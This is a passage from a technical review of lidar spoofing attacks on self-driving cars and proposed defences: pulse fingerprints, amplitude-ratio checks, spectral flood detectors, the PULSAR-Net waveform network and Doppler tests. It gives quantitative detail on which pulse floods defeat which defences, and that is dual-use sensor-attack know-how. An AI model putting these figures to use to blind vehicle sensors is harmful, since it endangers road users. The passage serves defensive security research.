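Reflection would alter some of the four properties more than others. The pulse count changes when a beam hits both a lamp post and the wall behind it, because each returns a copy of the burst and three pulses come back as six. A tilted surface changes the pulse widths. Spacing and amplitude ratio change less, because each compares two pulses that have been reflected in the same way.

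Reflection can also distort a more elaborate mark, which is the main objection to using one. Nonaka and colleagues mention earlier work that marked the emitted light with a fingerprint of amplitude variations based on AES, a standard encryption algorithm. An outsider cannot easily predict these variations, but a tilted or rough surface stretches the echo and blends neighbouring parts of the pattern, and noise can hide small variations in a weak echo. Two pulses hundreds of nanoseconds apart avoid the blending, though they carry much less information.

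### How often false pulses match by chance

Sato and colleagues suspected that the XT32 lost 2.1% of its points because some false pulses happened to have the right gap. Hayakawa and colleagues expressed this as a formula. If a flood delivers one pulse every T nanoseconds, and the receiver accepts gaps within a range w wide, then false pulses match the gap in a share

p = min(1, w/T)

of shots. The formula holds if T is well below the lidar's own gap.

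With a tolerance of 40 ns, false pulses 200 ns apart match 20% of shots, and pulses 100 ns apart match 40%. Pulses 40 ns apart or less always match, even though the lidar picks its gap at random, because every gap it could pick is close to the gap between some pair of false pulses.

The false pulses must also be stronger than the echo, and lasers overheat and weaken when they fire too often. This kept most fingerprinted lidars fairly safe until researchers produced a flood that was both dense and strong. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported that the new flood removed 96% of the XT32's points and 100% of those of another fingerprinted lidar, the Hesai AT128. The older kind of flood had removed at most 20%. They measured the new flood's effect indoors, 2 m from the lidar, over an area 20° wide and 16° high.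 At least 95% of the objects more than 6 m away in a public driving dataset would fit inside that area.

Ordinary flooding was enough to remove all points in the attacked area from a third fingerprinted lidar, the Livox Mid-360. Hayakawa and colleagues estimated that its tolerance was about six times as wide as the XT32's. Outdoors, the denser flood against the XT32 kept Apollo's detector from finding a car 12 m from the lidar, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

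The 2025 experiments also included a car driving at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian at the roadside, with the attack starting from about 110 m away. The most quoted result comes from ordinary flooding of the Livox Horizon, which has no fingerprint. The attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, roughly its braking distance.

With the fingerprinted AT128 at 60 km/h, the attack always succeeded beyond 40 m. Its success rate fell to 87% between 30 and 40 m and 50% between 20 and 30 m. The group blames the decline on missed signals in its own equipment and expects it can fix this. However, even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 m. If the success rate simply counts missed detections, the attack had no visible effect at that distance. The effect is clear between 50 and 70 m, where the detector always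 found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it.

Nobody has shown this attack making a self-driving car crash at such speeds. A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests. In a separate test at up to 5 km/h, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware hit an inflatable car that flooding had hidden from its lidar, but that lidar, a VLP-32C, had no fingerprint. Sato and colleagues reported their findings to five lidar suppliers and eight automated-driving companies.

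### Longer codes and tighter tolerances

Narrowing the tolerance from 40 ns to 4 ns would require an attacker to send ten times as many pulses to match every gap. Since each pulse lasts a few nanoseconds, the flood would become almost continuous light. Sato and colleagues estimated in their earlier study that a continuous beam needs roughly ten times the average power of a pulsed flood for a similar effect. But a narrower tolerance also allows less error in measuring genuine echoes, and makers have not published how much error their lidars need to allow.

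Adding pulses to the code shortens the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the laser's power, so a lidar that sends N pulses per measurement must divide the energy between them. Since the strength of an echo falls with the square of the distance, the range shrinks by a factor of √N. A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach 141 m with two and 100 m with four. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that need fewer pulses, or using a wavelength of 1,550 nm, which human eyes tolerate better. Randomizing the firing times doesn't reduce range, and the group recommends it for all future lidars.

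Longer codes would not stop a sufficiently dense flood of false pulses, because pulses that match every possible gap would also match a code with three gaps. The lidar could count pulses, as Velodyne's patent proposes, and reject a return with 30 pulses where it expected two. That would prevent a false point, but the pedestrian's echo would still be missing unless software could recover it from the full waveform, as Yoshida and colleagues attempt to do.

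### Checking the ratio of two pulses

The lidar chip that Nonaka and colleagues built at Keio University in Japan adds amplitude to the fingerprint. For each shot k, the lidar picks a random gap Δtₖ and a random ratio rₖ between the amplitudes of the first and second pulses. The ratio might be 5:3 for one shot and 4:5 for the next. The receiver measures the gap Δt and ratio r of each pair that arrives and accepts the pair only if

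|Δt − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r − rₖ| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances. A pair with the right gap and the wrong ratio fails.

The ratio of the two echoes' strengths does not depend on the surface, unlike the strength of a single echo. If a surface returns a fraction f of the light, pulses with amplitudes A₁ and A₂ come back as fA₁ and fA₂, and f cancels when the receiver divides one by the other. If the pair is sent at 5:3, a black car might return echoes of 5 and 3 units, and a white wall at the same distance might return 90 and 54, but both give a ratio of 1.67.

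This works only if both pulses hit the same spot, which they very nearly do. In 400 ns, a lidar that spins ten times a second turns about 0.0014°, which moves the beam 1 mm at 40 m.

The receiver's output must also be proportional to the light it receives. If a road sign returns so much light that the electronics clip both pulses to the same height, the measured ratio is 1 and the lidar rejects a genuine echo. Noise can cause the same error with faint echoes. If the measured height of each pulse is typically off by 5%, the ratio is off by about 7%. For a ratio near 1, a tolerance of ±0.05 would then reject almost half of the genuine pairs, so a lidar that must detect faint objects needs a looser tolerance.

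How much the ratio check helps depends on whether the attacker's pulses vary in strength. Suppose the lidar picks a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 for each shot and accepts errors of up to 0.05. If all the false pulses are equally strong, their ratio is always 1, so a flood that always matches the gap would pass on 10% of shots instead of 100%. The lidar could reject even more of these false pulses by never picking a ratio close to 1.

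False pulses of randomly varying strength are harder to exclude, because each pair has another chance of matching the right strength ratio. If the false pulses are 40 ns apart, a receive window of 1,330 ns contains about 33 of them. If the gap in a genuine pair is 400 ns, 23 of those false pulses are followed by another pulse 400 ns later. If each of the 23 pairs has an independent 10% chance of having the right ratio, at least one passes in 1 − 0.9²³, or 91%, of shots.

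The same calculation for less dense floods, with a gap between 250 and 450 ns and a tolerance of 40 ns in total, gives these rates of false matches:

| Time between false pulses | Gap check alone | Gap and ratio, equal pulses | Gap and ratio, varying pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ns | 20% | 2% | about 8% |
| 100 ns | 40% | 4% | about 25% |
| 40 ns | 100% | 10% | over 90% |

Nonaka and colleagues argue that matching both the gap and the ratio is very difficult in the time an attacker has. The figures support this for equal pulses but much less for a dense flood of uneven ones. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, since many of the weaker pulses would be no stronger than the genuine echo, which also passes the check. Tightening the tolerance so that each pair had only a 1% chance of matching the ratio would cut the 91% to 21%, but the lidar would then reject more faint echoes.

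### What the Keio experiment measured

The Keio lidar varies the strength of its pulses by changing how long it charges a capacitor before each one. Charging for 100 ns gives 10% of full amplitude, and charging for 1,000 ns gives 100%. The group tested the defence by flooding the prototype while it scanned a pedestrian 40 m away. When there was no attack, every measurement succeeded, with or without the ratio check. Under attack, no measurements succeeded without the check, but 73% succeeded with it, which was enough to make the pedestrian visible again.

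Losing the other 27% may not matter much. In the 2025 driving tests, flooding had to remove at least about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the object detector completely. A lidar that keeps 73% loses far less than that, provided the losses do not all fall on the pedestrian.

However, the group has yet to test the complete defence, in which the chip sends random pairs of pulses and checks them as they return. In this experiment, the group scanned the scene twice under attack, once with the laser driven at 80 volts and once at 50, and applied the ratio check to the recordings afterwards. The strong and weak pulses therefore came from separate scans instead of being a few hundred nanoseconds apart, and their strengths followed a fixed pattern that an attacker could have learned.

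The tests also used only the ordinary flooding attack from the earlier study by Sato and colleagues, not the denser flood that defeated commercial fingerprints or one with pulses of varying strength. All the tests took place indoors. The perfect score without an attack is encouraging, but it does not show how many genuine echoes the check would reject on a road with bright signs, distant dark cars and rain.

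Relay attacks would remain a problem even if all of this worked, because a relay copies both the pulses and the gap between them. The ratio check would catch a simple relay that sends back every pulse at the same strength, but not one that preserves the pulses' relative strengths. *D-SLAMSpoof* names relays as a direction for future attacks on lidars with random timing or fingerprints.

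## Repetition rate and full waveforms when a lidar is flooded with pulses

Flooding gets past random firing times and coded pairs because, among so many pulses, some always arrive at an acceptable moment. But the pulses are conspicuous in the raw signal, and if they come at regular intervals, a standard calculation reveals their repetition rate. The weaker genuine echo usually reaches the receiver too, so software with access to the full waveform can try to find it.

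### The rhythm of a flood

A frequency spectrum shows how strongly a signal repeats at each rate. To work it out for a series of short pulses, imagine a clock hand that turns f times a second. Whenever a pulse arrives, draw an arrow in the direction of the hand, with a length equal to the pulse's strength. Then lay the arrows end to end. The spectrum at frequency f is the straight-line distance from the start of the first arrow to the tip of the last. For pulses of strength Aₖ arriving at times tₖ, this is

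S(f) = |Σ Aₖ exp(−2πi f tₖ)|.

Suppose a lidar records light for 800 ns, and a flood delivers eight pulses of strength 1, spaced 100 ns apart. At 10 MHz (ten million turns a second), the hand makes exactly one turn between pulses, so all eight arrows point the same way and S is 8. At 5 MHz the hand makes half a turn, so each arrow cancels the one before it and S is 0. A single echo of strength 1 contributes one arrow, so S is 1 at every frequency. The flood therefore produces a narrow peak at 10 MHz, and others at 20 MHz, 30 MHz and so on. In practice the contrast is greater than eight to one, because the false pulses must be stronger than the echo to replace it.

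Random timing makes the arrows point in different directions, which lowers the peaks. If the attacker shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to J in either direction, the average height of the peak at frequency f is multiplied by sin(2πfJ)/(2πfJ). For shifts of up to 20 ns, this factor is 0.76 at 10 MHz, so the first peak falls from 8 to about 6. At 20 MHz it is 0.23, and the second peak nearly disappears. With shifts of up to 50 ns, the first peak disappears too. The arrows then point in random directions, and their sum is typically √8, about 2.8, at any frequency.

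Yoshida and colleagues shifted the pulses in their simulated floods by up to 20 ns, partly to defeat filters that detect a regular rhythm. The pulses were 100 ns apart on average, so by this calculation the main spectral peak would have kept about three quarters of its height. An attacker would need much more irregular timing to evade a spectral test.

### Detecting a flood in the raw signal

Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, developed a detector that looks for this kind of frequency signature in raw time-of-flight data. Yoshioka Lab's *LiDARセキュリティ最前線(2025年)* (2025), a set of slides from the same laboratory at Keio University, describes how such a detector works. It joins the signals that the lidar's light sensor recorded over several shots and subtracts the average level, because steady background light would otherwise produce a large peak at zero frequency. It then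 calculates the spectrum with a fast Fourier transform and reports an attack if any part of the spectrum exceeds a threshold.

Joining the records of several shots helps when the false pulses are far apart. If they arrive every 1,000 ns, a receive window of 1,330 ns contains only one or two, too few to show a rhythm. According to Yoshioka Lab, using two or more shots raised the detection rate by 5%. The gain may be modest because the receiver does not record between shots, so if the software simply joins the records end to end, the rhythm of the false pulses breaks at every join. Joining also gives genuine echoes a rhythm, since a flat wall returns one echo per shot at nearly the same delay, and the threshold has to be high enough to ignore it.

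According to the slides, raising the threshold reduces false alarms faster than it reduces detections, so a suitable setting can keep false alarms low and detections high. The slides include no absolute rates. Yoshida and colleagues report a success rate of at least 90% for the detector of Suzuki and colleagues on a car at cruising speed, but give no false-positive rate.

A moderate false-positive rate per shot might be tolerable when detecting flooding. If a lidar takes 57,600 shots per frame and 0.1% of normal shots exceed the threshold, each frame contains about 58 false alarms. A flood that covers 20° of a full turn affects about 3,200 shots, so a detector that caught only half of them would still flag 1,600. The software could wait for several hundred alarms in one part of the frame before reporting a flood. This would fail only if something ordinary, such as a bright fence, set off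 hundreds of neighbouring shots.

Spectral tests have also worked on simpler optical sensors. *Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks trained to recognise the spectrum of the genuine signal in photoelectric sensors, which detect objects with a beam of light. Its overall accuracy was above 99% against attackers who saturated the sensor or used simple spoofing, and a reduced version ran on a single-board computer. Lidar is a harder case because its echoes change with every surface the beam crosses.

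Detecting a flood may not require the raw signal. Sato and colleagues expect that the randomly scattered points would be easy to recognise in the finished point cloud, for example by their entropy (a measure of disorder). The spectral test, however, is fast and does not depend on the model of lidar. Neither test recovers the lost echoes. Sato and colleagues call recovery an open problem that depends heavily on the situation, and suggest that the car should at least slow down.

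### Finding the echo among the false pulses

Recovering objects from the point cloud alone is nearly impossible. In a flooded point cloud that Yoshida and colleagues examined, almost no point in the attacked area had a neighbour within 5 cm. Two standard noise filters removed some of the stray points but restored no objects. The group therefore built PULSAR-Net, a neural network that works on the full waveform.

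PULSAR-Net is designed to exploit two differences between a flood and an echo. First, direct laser light tends to be stronger and steadier than light scattered by a surface. Second, many lidars fire several lasers and record from several receivers at once to measure more points (8, 16 or 32 in the three commercial models that the group lists). An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar by the time it arrives, so all these receivers record the same false pulses at the same moments, whereas genuine echoes arrive at different times if the objects are at different distances.

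However, neighbouring receivers often point at the same object. Five beams spaced 0.2° apart cover only 28 cm of the back of a lorry 20 m ahead. If the lorry is square to the lidar, the distances differ by less than a millimetre and the five echoes coincide almost exactly. A test that rejected everything common to the five receivers would therefore reject the lorry's genuine echoes.

The next group of shots can resolve this. The lorry's echo will again arrive after about 133 ns, but the false pulses will usually arrive after a different delay, because the attacker does not time them to the lidar's firing. Software can use this difference if it compares neighbouring groups of shots as well as the receivers within one group.

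### From labels to points

PULSAR-Net takes in a whole scan at once, with 32 vertical angles, 1,800 horizontal angles and 800 time steps of 1 ns. It is a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks its input to find large patterns and then enlarges it to restore the detail. It labels each time step in each direction as background, echo or attack.

The software then sets every time step labelled as an attack to zero and leaves the rest of the waveform unchanged. The highest remaining peak gives the distance. For example, a waveform might contain false pulses of strength 5 at 60, 160, 260 and 360 ns, and an echo of strength 2 at 200 ns. An ordinary lidar would report one of the false pulses. Once the software has removed them, the highest peak is the echo at 200 ns, which corresponds to 30 m.

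The group also tried having a network predict the clean waveform directly, but this worked less well. The software has to reduce the resolution of the data to fit them into the network, which would blur a predicted waveform. When the network predicts labels instead, only the mask loses resolution, and the software applies it to the original recording.

The mask also removes any echo that coincides with a false pulse. If it removes 8 ns around each pulse, about 8% of echoes are lost when the pulses are 100 ns apart, and 20% when they are 40 ns apart. A very dense flood would therefore limit recovery even if the network labelled every time step correctly.

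Most of the design reduces the computation needed to make comparisons across the scan. The network splits its three-dimensional filters into two simpler operations, which cuts the number of parameters by over 97% in the group's example. It also applies attention, which relates distant parts of the data, along one axis at a time: horizontal angle, vertical angle and time. Removing attention lowered the share of points recovered in a simulated test from 86% to 68% and hardly changed the speed.

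Comparing waveforms across receivers and neighbouring directions matters more than the shape of each waveform. The full network scored 0.91 for overlap between its attack labels and the true attack pulses, where 1 is a perfect match, while a version that used only patterns over time scored 0.07.

### Results on simulated floods

KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used driving datasets, contain point clouds but no waveforms, so the group reconstructed them by turning each point into a bell-shaped pulse with the right delay and a height proportional to the point's intensity. They then added noise and a flood of pulses covering the 90° in front of the car. From each dataset, they used 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing.

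The table counts a point as recovered if it lies within 0.5 m of its original position along the beam. The last column gives the PointPillars detector's mean average precision on the nuScenes scenes, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The simple alternative averages the waveforms of all receivers that record at the same time and subtracts that average from each waveform.

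| Method | Receivers listening at once | Points recovered, nuScenes | Points recovered, KITTI | Detection score, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSAR-Net | 1 | 68% | 73% | 0.9 |
| PULSAR-Net | 4 | 83% | 90% | 60.0 |
| PULSAR-Net | 5 | 86% | 90% | 63.3 |
| PULSAR-Net | 25 | 86% | 90% | 64.0 |
| Average subtraction | 4 | 38% | 29% | 1.2 |
| Average subtraction | 55 | 36% | 45% | 3.0 |

With several receivers, PULSAR-Net recovered at least 82% of points in nuScenes and 89% in KITTI. Average subtraction recovered at most 39% in nuScenes and 46% in KITTI. Without any defence, about 3% of points were in the right place and the detection score was zero.

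Yoshida and colleagues attribute the poor results of subtraction to leftover attack pulses and weakened echoes. The lorry example suggests how severe the weakening can be, since echoes that coincide in all the receivers become part of the average and are removed when it is subtracted. Echoes from the road are weakened in the same way, because neighbouring beams at the same downward angle hit it at nearly the same distance.

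Five receivers gave almost the full benefit, and all three commercial lidars have more than that. With one receiver, the network still recovered 68% of the nuScenes points, but PointPillars detected almost no objects. The unrecovered points were probably scattered through the scene, which may impair detection more than gaps would. The share of recovered points therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a car will detect an obstacle.

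Even the best results fell somewhat short of normal detection. PointPillars scored 69.9 on nuScenes without an attack and up to 65.5 under attack with PULSAR-Net, which the group describes as almost the same. CenterPoint, another detector, fell further, from 72.7 to about 59.

### Tests with a real lidar

The group then worked with a major lidar supplier on a production-ready sensor that outputs full waveforms alongside its usual point cloud. Its 96 receivers operate simultaneously. The researchers flooded it with pulses from various positions and angles and used the network trained on simulated nuScenes data without adapting it to the sensor.

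The recordings comprise 700 frames with 3,106 hand-marked vehicles at distances of 3.4 to 59 m. With CenterPoint as the detector, PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by the attack when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. Without PULSAR-Net, all the detectors scored close to zero.

The paper describes five static and three driving sequences of 100 frames each, which would make 800 frames, but its results list only four static scenes, which matches the total of 700. The discrepancy matters little for the averages. The test was small either way, because a hundred frames of a static scene show mostly the same vehicles, so the 3,106 markings represent far fewer different situations.

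In the static scenes, all three detectors scored higher on the recovered data than on data recorded without an attack. CenterPoint's score rose from 67.1 without an attack to 69.4, but PointPillars gained only 0.1. The group attributes the gains to the extra information in the waveform, which is plausible, though four scenes are too few to rule out chance. The driving test has no attack-free baseline because the researchers could not repeat the drive without the attack. The detector might have missed some of the 27% of vehicles that stayed hidden even if there had been no attack.

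On an RTX 5090, a top-end desktop graphics card, PULSAR-Net processes 31.7 frames a second, more than the 10 to 20 that self-driving software typically needs. A smaller version reaches 69.9 frames a second but recovers 81% of points instead of 86%. To save computing power, the group proposes running the network only when a detector such as Suzuki and colleagues' has found an attack. Any attack the detector misses then goes uncorrected. If the detector missed one attacked frame in ten at random, vehicle recovery would fall from 92% to 83% in static scenes and from 73% to 66% when driving.

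The network could also create objects that do not exist. The detection scores penalise these, but the group has not analysed how often they appear during driving or whether they would make a car brake.

### How far the training carries over

PULSAR-Net was trained only on simulated attacks, and the simulation is simpler than a real receiver. It gives echoes and false pulses the same bell shape, although tilted surfaces stretch real echoes and strong light can saturate the receiver. It also includes only one echo per direction, because the original point clouds contain only one. The tests on the real lidar are good evidence that the network can handle some of these differences.

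Results were less even when the network was trained on one dataset and tested on another. A network trained on nuScenes recovered 82% of points in KITTI, compared with 90% for one trained on KITTI itself. A network trained on KITTI recovered only 59% of points in nuScenes, compared with 86% for one trained on nuScenes, and did worse than with a single receiver. The group thinks the first result suggests that the network has learned physical principles common to all lidars, but concedes that it may also rely on quirks of the simulation.

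A difference in echo strength between the datasets might explain the weaker transfer. The simulated false pulses have strengths between 3 and 8 in both datasets, while echoes reach 12 in KITTI and about 40 in nuScenes. A network trained on KITTI has not been trained on echoes of strength 30 and might misclassify one as an attack. Training on a wider range of echo strengths would show whether this is the cause.

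The group describes its simulated flood as stronger than any known attack, partly because it has more pulses. But Yoshioka Lab lists a flood more than twice as dense, which defeated the Hesai XT32's pulse fingerprint. Denser pulses cover more of the genuine echoes, so recovery rates against that flood may be lower than in the simulation.

### Attackers who vary their pulses

PULSAR-Net still recovered most points when the simulation gave each pulse a random strength, which removes one of the network's two cues. Random timing, which can hide a flood from a spectral test, does not help the attacker much either. All the receivers record the same irregular pattern, and a complicated pattern is less likely than a simple one to match across receivers by chance.

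To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to send different pulses to different receivers. Yoshida and colleagues consider this impractical because it would mean aiming several beams, each no more than 1 mm wide, at a moving lidar from distances such as 100 m. Light spreads as it travels, so focusing a near-infrared beam to a 1 mm spot at 100 m would take a flawless lens more than 20 cm across, even if the car were still and the air didn't disturb the beam.

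Reaching the receivers with unequal strength is much easier and can happen without any effort by the attacker. Each receiver looks in a slightly different direction, so the lidar's optics may pass more of the attacking light to some than to others. Average subtraction would then leave part of the flood in the receivers where it is strongest. A network can still recognise the shared timing, but the group's simulation uses identical false pulses in all receivers, and the paper does not test unequal ones separately. Where the flood is very weak, the echo remains the highest peak and needs no recovery.

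### Access to the waveform

The more immediate obstacle is that commercial lidars typically do not provide the raw waveforms that the detector of Suzuki and colleagues needs, as *D-SLAMSpoof* points out. PULSAR-Net has the same limitation.

The production-ready sensor shows that a manufacturer can provide full waveforms. Yoshida and colleagues urge other manufacturers to do the same and argue that most lidars should already have the data, since their light detectors receive the full signal. But a lidar can receive the full signal without digitising all of it. The chip built by Nonaka and colleagues records three samples per peak, which would not give PULSAR-Net a waveform to analyse.

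The volume of data is also large. A scan in PULSAR-Net's format contains about 46 million values, so ten scans a second produce 460 million, compared with 576,000 points a second in the finished point cloud. A manufacturer could avoid sending all this to the car's computer by processing it inside the lidar. That would be relatively easy for a spectral detector, which only needs to output a warning, but harder for PULSAR-Net, whose published speed depends on a desktop graphics card.

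## Doppler shift of a lidar return

An attacker can choose the strength, shape and arrival time of a false pulse, but has less control over its frequency, which depends partly on how the attacker and the lidar are moving. Light that returns from an approaching object has a slightly higher frequency than when it left. Hu and colleagues propose using this Doppler shift to tell whether light made a round trip or came straight from an attacker.

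### Two shifts against one

Suppose a lidar sends out light of frequency f₀ while approaching a fixed object at speed v. Because the lidar is moving forward, the light reaches the object at the higher frequency f₀c/(c − v), where c is the speed of light. The lidar then drives into the reflected waves, which raises the frequency again by a factor of (c + v)/c. The returning light has the frequency

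f = f₀(c + v)/(c − v).

Since v is much smaller than c, the shift is almost exactly 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Light from a fixed attacker's own laser travels only one way, so its shift is v/λ.

For a 905 nm lidar approaching at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the echo shifts by 44 MHz and the false signal by 22 MHz. Both shifts are tiny compared with the light's frequency of about 331 million MHz.

Only movement along the line of sight produces a Doppler shift. If the object is 60° off the direction of travel, both shifts halve, and at 90° they vanish. They also vanish when nothing is moving, so Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work at or near zero relative speed. The method would not protect a car waiting at a crossing from an attacker who hides a pedestrian just before the car sets off.

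### Fixed, moving and frequency-matching attackers

A spoofed signal is easiest to detect when the attacker is at the roadside and every real object in the scene is known to be fixed. The car can then use its own speed to calculate the shift that each echo should have, and reject any signal with half that shift. On a real road, however, a shift of 22 MHz could also come from a van ahead driving at 10 m/s in the same direction.

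To allow for moving objects, Hu and colleagues calculate each object's speed in two ways, which should agree for a real object. One uses the Doppler shift and assumes the light made a round trip. The other uses the change in distance and direction between successive measurements. The table shows the closing speeds that a car driving at 20 m/s would calculate for false objects straight ahead. The group simulated the first three cases, and the last follows from the same formulas.

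| Attacker | False object | Speed from Doppler shift | Speed from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the roadside | Fixed obstacle | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Driving at the car's speed | Fixed obstacle | 0 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Fixed at the roadside | Vehicle keeping a constant gap | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Fixed at the roadside | Vehicle driving ahead at 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

The vehicle keeping a constant gap matters because it could hide a real obstacle behind it without giving the car a reason to brake.

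In the last case the two speeds agree, so the check misses the spoof. This happens whenever the false object closes at half the attacker's closing speed. Hu and colleagues derive the general condition for movement in two dimensions and describe an attacker who adjusts their speed to meet it. But for movement along one line, a fixed attacker can meet it by choosing suitable false distances.

The group proposes comparing results with a second lidar on a vehicle moving at a different speed. If the second vehicle drives at 10 m/s, the same spoof makes its lidar calculate a speed of 5 m/s for the false vehicle, while the first car's lidar calculates 10 m/s. The mismatch reveals the spoof because one vehicle can't have both speeds. The group's numerical examples show that the comparison fails if the two lidars move at the same speed, as cars in the same stream of traffic often do.

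An attacker who can tune the laser's frequency can avoid the mismatch. To fake a fixed obstacle from the roadside, the attacker would add the missing 22 MHz. The amount depends on the victim's speed, so a lidar moving at 10 m/s would require 11 MHz. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that several lidars time their pulses to hit the same object simultaneously. Against an attacker with k tunable transmitters, this defense would need at least k + 1 lidars, all moving at different speeds.

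This would be hard to arrange in traffic, because the vehicles would need a secure radio link, a clear view of the same spot and very precise timing. A second lidar with a clear view of the spot could also provide a simpler check, because it should not detect the false object unless the attacker has spoofed it too.

### Allowing for noise and acceleration

Two measurements of the same speed rarely agree exactly, so Hu and colleagues collect n speeds of each kind and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The simplest such test, a t-test, divides the gap between the averages by s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation of a single measurement. If s is 1 m/s and there are 50 measurements of each kind, the divisor is 0.2 m/s, so chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 10 m/s.

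Braking and bumpy roads change the car's speed between measurements. The full version therefore compares speed and acceleration together, using Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several quantities. The test assumes that the errors are normally distributed, and the group warns that it will be less accurate if real vibration is not.

The group simulated a motorway, a slip road and a city street, with car speeds of 33, 20 and 11 m/s and accelerations of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 m/s². In each case the closing speed was half the car's speed. The researchers set targets of a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate in advance, then calculated how many measurements it would take to reach them. In the worst case, when only 10% of the signals were false, it took about 50.

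A false-positive rate of 5% would be far too high on the road. The group estimates that a 16-beam lidar turning 20 times a second collects 50 measurements in 150 ms. At that rate, a car that kept testing one real object would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would require more measurements or leave more attacks undetected.

Averaging is also a poor way to find occasional false signals. If one return in ten is false, the average moves by only a tenth of the error, whereas a single return that is wrong by 8 m/s would stand out clearly from a scatter of 1 m/s. Hu and colleagues present checking each return separately as a strength of the Doppler test, but the statistical version does not do this.

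There are also reasons to doubt the figure of 50:

- The simulation assumes a 3% error in both the speed and the acceleration calculated from distances. If each distance is off by 2 cm and measurements are 50 ms apart, the speed of a single point is off by about 0.6 m/s, which is reasonable. But its acceleration is off by about 20 m/s², four times the strongest acceleration in the simulation.
- The simulated signal-to-noise ratios run from one in a million to one in 10,000. Combining 256 samples, as the simulation does, improves the ratio at most 256-fold. If the ratio has its usual meaning, that leaves the signal at under 3% of the noise, with no visible peak to measure.
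- For a roadside attacker who fakes a fixed obstacle, the group set the Doppler speed at twice the speed from distances, but their own derivation gives half. If the simulation used the true speed from distances, this doubled the gap between the two, and a correct test would need roughly four times as many measurements.

### What the bench test measured

Hu and colleagues calculated all the detection results, but they also built a small optical bench with a 635 nm red laser. A beam splitter sent half of the light to a fixed mirror and half to a mirror on a motorised camera slider. When the two halves recombined, they produced a beat at the Doppler frequency. With the mirror moving at 0.75 cm/s, the beat was 24.10 kHz, as expected. At 1.50 cm/s it was 48.72 kHz, which corresponds to 1.55 cm/s, an error of about 3%.

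This confirms that a simple receiver can measure the two-way shift. But the experiment had no second laser acting as the attacker, so it did not compare a two-way shift with a one-way shift. The group's outdoor attack on a commercial lidar produced false points, but the group did not measure the Doppler shift of those points. Mirrors also return far more light than ordinary surfaces, though the researchers expect a stronger laser and optical filters to make up for the difference.

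The most important difference from a car's lidar is that the bench laser shone continuously. One cycle of a 24 kHz beat takes about 41 microseconds, so a 5 ns pulse would cover only about 1/8,000 of it.

### Why a short pulse hides the shift

Shifts at driving speeds are much larger, but still too small to show up clearly in one pulse. During a 5 ns pulse, a 44 MHz shift moves the light wave ahead by 0.22 of a cycle and a 22 MHz shift moves it ahead by 0.11, so the receiver would have to distinguish the two by a difference of 0.11 of a cycle.

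The same limit appears in the spectrum. As *Understanding the physics of coherent LiDAR* (Piggott, 2020) derives, a signal that lasts for a time T has a spectrum proportional to

sin(πTf)/(πTf),

where f is the distance from its central frequency. This first falls to zero at f = 1/T. For a 5 ns pulse, that is 200 MHz on either side of the centre, so the central peak is 400 MHz wide. The two peaks that the test has to separate are only 22 MHz apart and overlap almost completely.

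With a strong signal or many pulses, a receiver could still estimate the centre of a broad peak, but it would need a reference to compare the echo with. On the bench, the reference was light from the same laser. A pulsed lidar's laser has switched off by the time the echo returns, so the lidar would need a stable reference that runs continuously, and its pulses would have to keep a fixed relation to that reference. This is a bigger change than adding the mixer and converters that Hu and colleagues list.

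Another problem is the assumption that the attacker transmits at exactly the lidar's frequency, which Hu and colleagues say an attacker can find in the product specification. Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022) report in *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption* that two laser diodes from the same batch can differ from their nominal wavelength by more than 0.5 nm. At 1,550 nm, an error of 0.5 nm is about 62 GHz, almost 5,000 times the 13 MHz difference between a one-way and a two-way Doppler shift at 20 m/s.

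A receiver precise enough to measure the Doppler shift would therefore reject most other lasers for having the wrong frequency, whatever their motion. An attacker who could tune a laser to within a few megahertz of the lidar's frequency could probably add the missing 13 MHz Doppler shift as well, so the Doppler test is useful only against attackers who match the lidar's frequency but misjudge or ignore the car's speed.

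### Lidars that measure Doppler shift directly

FMCW lidars avoid the problem of short pulses because the laser shines continuously and is still available as a reference when the echo returns. A 100-microsecond measurement has a spectral peak about 10 kHz wide, narrow enough to easily separate shifts of 13 and 26 MHz.

Distance and motion both change the beat frequency, so the lidar sweeps its frequency up and then down to separate their effects. If a 1,550 nm lidar sweeps at 100 MHz per microsecond and approaches an object 60 m away at 20 m/s, the delay alone would give a beat of 40 MHz, and the Doppler shift is 26 MHz. The shift reduces the beat to 14 MHz on the upward sweep and raises it to 66 MHz on the downward one. The average of the two beats gives the distance, and half their difference gives the speed.

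An FMCW lidar could compare the speed measured from Doppler shift with the speed calculated from changes in distance without new optics, because its laser can be steady enough. The laser in *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) stayed within 100 kHz of its intended sweep, equivalent to a speed error of about 0.08 m/s. Hu and colleagues did not try this comparison.

FMCW lidars also resist light from other sources. Piggott explains that the receiver detects only light close in frequency to its own laser, which excludes nearly all sunlight. This would also exclude most pulses from an ordinary spoofer. Cost has kept these lidars from replacing pulsed ones, and Nonaka and colleagues still describe it as a barrier in 2026.

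### Spoofing an FMCW lidar

Rezaei and colleagues argue that a determined attacker could still spoof an FMCW lidar. They had no commercial one with a steered beam to test, so they simulated both the lidar and the attacker.

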